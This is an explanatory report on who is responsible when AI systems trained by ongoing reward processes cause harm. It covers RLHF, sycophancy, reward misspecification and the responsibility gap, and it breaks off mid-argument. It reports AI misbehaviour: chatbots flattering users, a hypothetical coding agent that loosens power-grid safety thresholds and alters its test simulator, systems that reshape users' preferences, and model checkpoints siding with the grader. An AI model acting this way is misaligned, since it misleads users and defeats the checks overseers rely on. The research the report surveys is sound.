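# Responsibility for AI systems whose objectives are set by ongoing reward processes

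## How a reward process shapes a system, and what responsibility means

Many AI systems get their objectives from rewards rather than from written rules. A developer scores the system's behaviour with a number, the reward signal, and adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers often continue this process after release, using users' reactions, so the system's behaviour keeps changing and what earns a high score may change too. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who should be held responsible when such a system causes harm.

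A simple example is a chatbot whose users can give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer counts each thumbs-up as a good score and uses the scores to retrain the chatbot. Users are slightly more likely to give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, so the retrained chatbot agrees more, even though nobody told it to flatter them. It praises a weak business plan, or takes one side in a quarrel after hearing only that side's account. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes something similar happening with ChatGPT in April 2025, although the use of these ratings was one of several changes in that update.

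### Reinforcement learning, step by step

The chatbot is retrained through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, guided by a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current situation, here the room's temperature. An action is what the system does in that state, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. The policy is the learned rule for choosing actions.

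At the start, the policy is more or less random and the temperature fluctuates. The training procedure then repeatedly makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, until the policy settles into something like "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The designer writes only the score, and the training procedure arrives at this rule by searching for a policy that scores highly.

Heating a cold room takes a few steps before any reward arrives, so training has to look at a sum over time:

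$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right]$$

Training searches for the policy, $\pi$, that makes $J(\pi)$ as large as possible. Here $r_t$ is the reward for the state and action at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the sequences of events the policy might produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

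Suppose the room starts at 65°F, gains two degrees for each step with the heater on and loses one for each step with it off. The policy above gives temperatures of 65, 67, 69, 71 and 70, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the sum is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 2.2. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it is about 0.44, because the rewards come late and a lower $\gamma$ gives late rewards less weight. A policy that leaves the heater off scores zero for either value of $\gamma$.

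The same terms apply to a chatbot. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) treats the conversation so far as the state, the next answer as the action, and measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the reward. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation.

### Training on human preferences and other signals

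A language model is first trained to predict text. If asked a question at that stage, it may just continue the text the way similar text continues on the web, rather than answer. Lambert describes the three steps that became standard after OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. First, the developer trains the model on roughly ten thousand examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the format. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers to tens of thousands of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

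The middle step turns choices into numbers. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

$r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one, and if one scores a point higher, the predicted chance that they prefer it is 73%. Training infers these scores from people's choices, so if people pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100, the reward model learns to score it about 0.2 points higher.

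Training then maximises that score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that drift. At the optimum of this formula, the odds of a higher-scoring answer over a lower-scoring one are multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their scores. In the flattery case, suppose a model at first gives the agreeable and the less agreeable answer equally often. With $\beta = 1$ it ends up agreeable 55% of the time, which matches people's choices. With $\beta = 0.1$ it ends up agreeable about 88% of the time. Real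 training is more complicated than a choice between two answers, but the example shows how a slight tilt in people's choices can become a strong habit in the model.

Unlike the first formula, this second one has no sum over time and no discount factor. In the standard set-up, an episode is one prompt and one answer, scored once at the end, although developers can also train over longer exchanges. When someone uses the system, an answer affects what they write next and perhaps what they do next week. If a flattering answer gets an immediate thumbs-up but later leads to a bad decision, the score doesn't take that decision into account.

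*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, treats flattery as a predictable outcome when preference labels reward affirmation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues measured how much the labels do so in three public collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. In Community Alignment, the two figures were almost equal. The tilt towards agreement was also often strongest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. These results weaken the claim that people reward flattery across the board. But none of the three collections consists of thumbs-up clicks inside a product, and in Chatbot Arena,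 where ordinary users vote between two models' answers, the tilt was 23 percentage points on mistaken claims about moral and personal matters.

Human preference is now only one source of reward. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a shift towards feedback from other AI models and towards verified rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. An AI judge's feedback has its own bias, which depends on its grading instructions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values drawn at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

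Developers also combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and it says the final behaviour results from which signals it chooses and how it weights them. So the objective of a commercial chatbot is usually a blend of signals, which the developer can change at the next round of training.

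### What changes after release

Whether and when another round follows depends on the arrangement. In the simplest one, the system is trained once and its weights are then fixed, so after release the same input always produces the same probabilities over responses. The system's behaviour can still shift somewhat, because people bring it new kinds of problems and the deployer, the firm that puts it to use, can rewrite the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation.

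Under periodic retraining, the developer releases a new version every few weeks or months. OpenAI reported five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one ChatGPT model in about a year. For each update, its staff made and tested many small adjustments, combined them, ran the result through evaluations and hands-on checks, and tried it on a small share of users. The weights change only at an update, and the reward function may change at the same time, since OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new signals.

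Live updating shortens the cycle to hours. The developer gathers reactions to the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs tests and ships the next checkpoint. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor can do this as often as every five hours. A user may therefore work with several checkpoints in one day under the same product name. Engineers also call training "online" when new preference data arrive during training, but that kind of training can finish before anyone outside the firm sees the model.

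The remaining option is to keep the weights fixed and add a memory that learns from feedback. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's version of such a system on 97 simulated bank-service tasks, with four attempts at each. After every attempt, the model received a verdict and wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later. With only pass-or-fail verdicts, the success rate of one model, Mistral Large, rose to 1.6 times its rate without the memory. When the model was also shown the correct solution after failed attempts, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline. The conditions were favourable because the tasks repeated and the verdicts contained no errors, whereas feedback from real customers would be noisier. Even so, the model's behaviour changed substantially without any change to its weights.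 Software filtered and merged the stored rules, and no person reviewed them.

A system's memory of a user can also affect how much it flatters them. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any retraining. This was the largest effect in their study.

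### Three kinds of feedback

This report has used "feedback" in several senses, and Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three of them. In control feedback, the system uses the current state to choose its action. The chatbot bases its next answer on what the user has just written, so it may sound different to an anxious user than to a cheerful one, even though its policy stays the same. Every chatbot has control feedback, including one whose weights never change.

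Behaviour feedback runs from data back to the policy, which is the system's rule for choosing what to do. For example, clicks on a chatbot's answers this month go into training, and next month the chatbot has a different rule for choosing what to write. Periodic retraining and live updating both work this way. Gilbert and colleagues have in mind any improvement of the deployed system from experience, including better prompting. On that reading, a memory that fills up with lessons also counts, though it fits less neatly because the weights do not change.

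Exogenous feedback passes through the world outside the system. People who talk to an agreeable chatbot every day may come to expect agreement, bring it more personal decisions, or stop asking friends who would object. Their clicks and questions then reflect habits that the chatbot helped to form, and the reward function has no term for that influence. This can happen even when the chatbot's weights are fixed, because it can still change its surroundings in ways that nobody could specify in advance. Gilbert and colleagues point to the effects that chatbots already have on web search and on many kinds of writing.

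The three kinds also apply where no algorithm runs the whole loop. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy, describes companies' strategic use of machine learning as "human-driven RL". Employees carry out part of the loop when they look at the results, decide what to reward next and retrain the system.

### Four senses of responsibility

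Suppose a user invests her savings in a business that the chatbot praised, and loses them. The question "who is responsible?" has at least four meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complain in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people debating AI often don't specify which one they mean.

One of the four kinds of responsibility is culpability, or blame for past conduct. To blame someone is to hold that they did wrong without justification or excuse. Culpability is the most serious of the four and the hardest to establish, because it depends on what a particular person intended, knew or controlled.

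Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was thinking mainly of public bodies, and they add an everyday moral version in which people owe one another answers to "why" questions. The chatbot's developer could be obliged to explain to a regulator why it counted clicks, even if the explanation shows that no one did anything wrong.

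Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear some other legal consequence. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart listed it as a separate sense of responsibility in 1968. A firm can be liable without being to blame, because some laws require it to pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless (strict liability).

The last sense is forward-looking and applies before the user loses anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it active responsibility, the duty to see that a system does not damage other people's rights and interests, and ideally that it benefits them. An engineer or manager can fail in this duty because they do not realise it exists, as when a manager sincerely believes that side effects on users are somebody else's responsibility. They can also fail because they know their duty but lack the training, motivation or standing to act on it.

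### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The action must originate in the person, who must have enough control over it, and the person must know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both conditions to Aristotle. On a standard account, having control means that the person could have done otherwise, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* calls this a partial answer.

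The knowledge condition has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. To be directly to blame, he would plausibly have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, and what might follow. Some add that he would also have to be aware of an alternative.

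Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible for a consequence. Some say John must have foreseen a broken arm, or an injury of that kind, while others say it is enough that he foresaw someone might get hurt. Many instead consider what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not he did. Most hold that ignorance excuses a person only partly, or not at all, when it is his own fault, as it would be if John had ignored a warning sign above the button.

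A changing objective makes the knowledge condition harder to apply. When the chatbot's developer decides to count clicks, it knows that a thumbs-up will score well, but not which answers next month's users will like or which ways of pleasing them training will strengthen. The developer is probably aware that rewarding approval could teach some harmful habit, but it may well not foresee this specific harm, so whether it meets the condition depends on how much foresight blame requires. The developer's knowledge also goes out of date, because test results describe the checkpoint that was tested, and the user may have been talking to a later one.

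It becomes harder to tell who controls the objective because several parties can now change it. Engineers choose the signals and their weighting, users supply the clicks, and a deployer may add instructions or a memory. Coeckelbergh discusses this as the problem of "many hands" and adds that an investigator has to find out when each party acted as well as what it did. One of his examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after users interacted with it. A published analysis placed responsibility mainly on Tay's designers, its developers and those who decided to release it. Coeckelbergh does not find it entirely clear why the users should bear much less responsibility.

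Some philosophers conclude that learning systems create a responsibility gap, in which somebody should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, accepts that these cases pose a serious difficulty but argues that the difficulty is an abundance of responsibility, not a shortage.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the wiring behind John's button changes every week, depending on how the gym's members reacted the week before. When John presses the button, he does not know exactly what it will start, and the members have influenced the wiring. But he knows that the wiring changes, he can test the button before the gym opens, and he can put last week's wiring back.

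## Why a reward cannot state everything people want

Before training a system on rewards, a developer has to express what people want in a form that a computer can score, a task researchers call value specification. This takes one line for the thermostat but is harder for a chatbot. Users want its answers to be true, useful, tactful and brief, and they want advice that will still look good in a year. A thumbs-up captures only part of this. Any difference between what the reward scores and what the relevant people value is called misspecification.

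OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss this case and argue that reward misspecification is usually predictable and largely unavoidable, for the same reasons that contracts between people have gaps.

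### A reward function as an incomplete contract

A complete contract would state what the person hired receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts cover far fewer cases. Even an agreement that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, has no clause about a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for most of them in reward design. The parties cannot think of every contingency, and covering those they do think of takes time and money. A term is also of little use if no court could check whether someone had kept it. Similarly, a developer may care whether a conversation leaves the user better off a year later but have no workable way to score that. Two firms may also leave a question open deliberately, because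 they expect to renegotiate when they know more or expect a court to settle it. A developer who plans to adjust the reward at next month's retraining makes a similar choice, and the gap affects users until then.

People manage with incomplete contracts because courts, norms and common sense fill the gaps. Suppose a worker agrees to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box, and a vase later appears in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. She can also tell when they no longer apply, and may rightly let the vase fall if the boxes hold equipment for treating badly injured people.

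A robot that gets a reward for each box and no penalty for breakage will ignore the vase. The institutions and customs that complete the worker's contract affect the robot only if somebody designs it to respond to them. A blanket rule against breaking things would not be enough, as the medical case shows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to predict which actions a community would condemn and to count that condemnation against those actions.

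Language models have narrowed this gap since 2018. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of norms, and most would probably advise walking around the vase. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the training of language models as an incomplete contract. One of its examples is a model that suggests an evening at a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol.

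A model may also have the relevant knowledge without acting on it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language models that negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then carried them out. The models left out contingencies they could have included in ordinary language, and they broke their agreements when doing so benefited them. Telling them not to do these things helped, but often made the deals substantially less valuable. This evidence is indirect, because a contract between two programs is only loosely similar to a reward function. But it suggests that fluency in human language is not enough to make a model fill the gaps in an agreement or keep to it.

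### How a small change in weight can change the answer

Commercial chatbots blend several reward signals, so developers have to decide how much each one counts. The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward, which covers accuracy and usefulness, and 0.4 on thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has weight $w$ and the main reward has the remaining $1-w$, the totals are

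$$\text{candid} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The two replies score the same at $w = 0.375$. At $w = 0.3$ the candid reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62, and at $w = 0.4$ the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

The developer has only raised $w$ from 0.3 to 0.4, perhaps to make the chatbot friendlier, and nobody has written a rule in favour of flattery. As in the earlier flattery example, a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model magnifies the small difference in reward between the two replies. With $\beta = 0.01$, a model that at first gives the two replies equally often ends up flattering about 0.2% of the time at $w = 0.3$ and about 88% of the time at $w = 0.4$.

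Other answers may not change. Suppose a user wants reassurance about a dangerous mix of medicines, and the flattering reply scores only 0.2 on the main reward, with the other three scores as before. The preferred reply changes at about $w = 0.55$, so a developer who tried $w = 0.4$ only on medical questions would see no problem.

A flawed reward can also look sound when a developer checks it against ordinary answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model initially gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is very strong in the third answer, and the answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it seems to work. But the third answer,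 which is the worst, scores highest, so strong optimization pushes the model towards it.

When a reward combines several goals, a model can learn only the part that is easiest to earn. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earns points for correct answers and for using the required format. When the problems are too hard for the model, it learns to format its answers perfectly while its accuracy stays near zero.

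Economists have studied a similar problem in pay, and they sometimes advise rewarding the measurable part of a job less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. It may be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to tie pay to test scores, which would draw time away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. For a chatbot, this could mean giving clicks a low weight or leaving them out of the reward, even though they are plentiful and easy to collect.

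### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' result to AI. They assume that an answer has several qualities, that the evaluation scores only some of them, that effort is limited, and that the system's behaviour responds to the score. It follows in their model that the system puts too little effort into the qualities that go unscored. For each quality $i$ they define a distortion index:

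$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{v_i} + (1-\lambda) \ \text{ if the evaluation scores it,} \qquad D_i = 1-\lambda \ \text{ if not}$$

Here $v_i$ is how much people value quality $i$, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ is how far the reward, rather than people's real aims, drives behaviour. As an invented example, let $\lambda = 0.5$, and suppose the reward weights pleasing the user at twice its true value, weights accuracy at 0.8 of its true value, and omits the user's long-term interests. The indices are then 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5. If the qualities are equally hard to produce, the model predicts too much effort on pleasing the user, too little on accuracy, and an even greater shortfall on the user's long-term interests.

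Wang and Huang add that the problem grows when a system uses tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Their main result makes the simplifying assumption that effort on one quality never improves another, though an accurate answer may also please the user. Anyone computing the index must also estimate how much people value each quality, which is the original problem of value specification.

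*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much damage can result when a person cares about several attributes of the world but a machine's proxy objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and wants to maximize the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the model caps the sum of the four values' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer uses the first two as the proxy. The table follows the system from an invented starting point, assuming that no value can fall below zero.

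| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, giving up a little diversity and well-being brings a lot of revenue and engagement, so the designer's total rises from 16 to 20 along with the proxy. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising, but the designer's total falls and ends lower than it started.

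Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results about this pattern. If optimization settles down, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. Their main theorem shows that the final result can be arbitrarily bad, whatever proxy the designer chooses and whatever method the machine uses, if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each additional unit of any attribute brings less benefit or requires a greater sacrifice. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the omitted attribute cannot fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

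The theorem concerns optimization carried to its end, and it doesn't show when harm begins. An omitted attribute is safe if it does not compete with the proxy for resources. Some researchers call a proxy hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cautions that this alone doesn't show whether training will produce a harmful policy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. If large errors are rare enough, the proxy stays useful under heavy optimization. As they become more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful.

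Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make a fixed reward for outcomes safe. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A developer could forbid either trick after spotting it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Their theorem sets a minimum on the information that the proxy $\hat r$ must carry about the true reward $r^*$:

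$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d(V^\dagger, \varepsilon)$$

$V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable performance, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly the performance to expect from a system that maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. The function $d$ measures the distance between $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$ in bits. $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable system could bring about any one outcome.

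The minimum depends heavily on these numbers. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million such choices, which a company with many users could collect. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for the coding agent, where specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their first theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, though they relax this by grouping similar outcomes. The claim that a safe reward is out of reach therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real system.

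They also prove that even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on the starting point if the designer limits how hard the system optimizes it. The penalty for drifting from the starting model and stopping training early both impose such a limit, but they also limit how much good the system can do.

### Correcting the proxy repeatedly

Another safeguard in an ongoing reward process is that the developer can change the proxy when things go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by having the person look at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off.

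Without further assumptions, correction cannot guarantee improvement. The machine might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue between two checks, so only switching it off at once is sure to avoid a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy. The person can then guarantee improvement by including the attributes that currently matter most in the proxy and revising it before the machine has moved far. In the table, revenue and engagement quality belong in the proxy at the start, when both are scarce. By the midpoint all four attributes matter equally, and a designer who checks then can stop the machine at 20 instead of letting it end at 14.1.

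For this guarantee to hold, the designer has to observe diversity and well-being at each check, even though a main reason for leaving such things out of a proxy is that they are hard to measure. The designer also has to know how much each attribute matters and act faster than the machine changes the world. Live updating helps with speed, but the harm from a flattering answer may take months to appear, and collecting the same clicks more often will not reveal it.

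Correction also fails if the machine interferes with it. In the model, the machine cannot affect the person's revisions, but that assumption is less secure when the revisions depend on people who talk to the machine every day.

### Systems that influence their own objective

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward function while also trying to maximize it. The paper compares such a system to a child who will choose a career by asking one parent for advice. If the parent recommends banking, the child's reward function becomes the banker's, which is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, whereas a recommendation of medicine makes it the doctor's, which gives a reward of 1.

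Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the system's actions change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. If both parents are bound to give the same answer, asking only reveals a fact the child cannot change, and the process is uninfluenceable. In an intermediate kind of process, the system cannot change the average but can still affect the result. In their chess example, a coin toss decides which side a player takes, and the player earns a point if that side wins. The player can secretly swap the reward so that the point is earned when the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose victory earns the point, but the player can now earn it by losing on purpose, which is much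 easier.

In a small simulation, when both parents would have said "doctor", the highest-scoring policy was never to ask them. Until it asked, the system treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the banker's money, which counted as 4.9 points. The same behaviour scored −0.1 under the reward function the system would have learned by asking.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This applies to ongoing reward processes, which developers deliberately keep open to change. One remedy is to score the system by the reward people would have chosen if it had never been switched on. A rough equivalent for a chatbot would be to use the judgements of people who had never talked to it, but the developer would then lose current users' feedback.

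Unlike a typical chatbot, the simulated system was trained on the whole process, including the effect of its actions on its later reward. A chatbot whose training scores one answer at a time gets no reward for making next month's users easier to please. It can still shift their preferences by accident, and the next round of training will build on that shift. Live products also offer easier ways to get a high score, which are discussed later with users' reactions.

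### Several answers to "do what the user wants"

People's preferences change even when nobody manipulates them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Doing what Alice wants could mean following either instruction. Suppose that training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up eating badly and feeling content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

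To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues give a person a separate reward function for each state of mind and let the system's actions change that state. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he wants to see them all the time. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each later one scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they come, the total is positive by the third step, so the system is rewarded for converting him. Collecting fresh feedback would not fix this, since the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

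They compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to turn the user into someone easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the user finally approves |
| The user's at the start | Early views become permanent, or the user reaches an old goal and hates it |
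| The views the user would have had without the system | The system cannot help the user improve on those views, and may still exert harmful influence |
| The user's at each moment, with any influence on their views forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| The user's immediate reaction to each step | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the user that the designer considers the right one | Somebody must decide which version that is |
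| Every version of the user, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Carroll and colleagues see the usual training on human comparisons as close to judging an answer by the user's final view, because people rate an answer after reading it. So an answer can score well by persuading the reader that it is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

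A shorter time horizon does not reliably remove harmful influence. Converting Bob increases the reward only over several steps, so a system that looks one step ahead would not try to convert him. But clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account.

One cannot tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, as it might if a tutor got a reluctant pupil to enjoy a subject. They don't conclude that helping people is hopeless. People often help friends whose wishes are changing, in ways the friends accept, without a theory of which wishes should take priority.

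Later work has looked at how preferences change in practice and across groups. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed people's moral choices over several sessions and found that some participants relied on fewer considerations over time. If they had grown careless, a developer should probably use their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, the later answers would be better. The answers alone don't show which happened. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models whole populations and finds effects that are hard to predict from models of a single user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should measure and govern AI's influence on people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. That would make the influence visible, but somebody would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

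### What the reward selects and what the system pursues

Even a perfect reward might not determine which aim a system learns. The reward makes some behaviours more likely during training, but afterwards the policy normally chooses its actions without seeing any score. If two different aims lead to the same behaviour throughout training, they earn the same reward, and the system may end up with either. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong aim. An "aim" here means a pattern in what the system does, and it need not involve anything like a human wish.

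In an early experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar result with a simulated mouse and a piece of cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, some trained policies still went to the corner. They still navigated well, which suggests a wrong goal rather than a general failure.

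The same thing happens in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but the model learned to choose by position, and its behaviour also shifted on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a system learns from an engineer's always-accurate labels to judge whether computer code is correct. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and both would fit the training data equally well.

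A system may also come to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers changed what the model believed the grader would reward, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The checkpoints often sided with the grader, and this tendency grew as training went on. In a separate test, the researchers trained another model to exploit flaws in its reward, and its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33% to 86%. Finished products usually also go through safety training, so these figures may not apply to them.

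The chatbot that flatters could have learned to flatter in either way. Clicks may have too much weight in the reward, in which case lowering that weight should help. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. In data like that, "agree with the user" and "agree when the user is right" earn nearly the same reward. To separate them, the developer needs training examples in which the user is wrong and the candid answer scores higher.

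## The view that nobody can fairly be blamed

A developer who cannot write down everything people want or be sure which aim a system has learned has a ready excuse when the system does harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias built a general argument on this kind of excuse and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility leave nobody to blame for much of what learning machines do.

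### Matthias's argument

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its operator. The instructions describe how the device will behave, and someone who uses it as described takes over control of it from the maker. If a person burns their house down while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is, because candles are not supposed to explode. Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when a machine learns while it operates:

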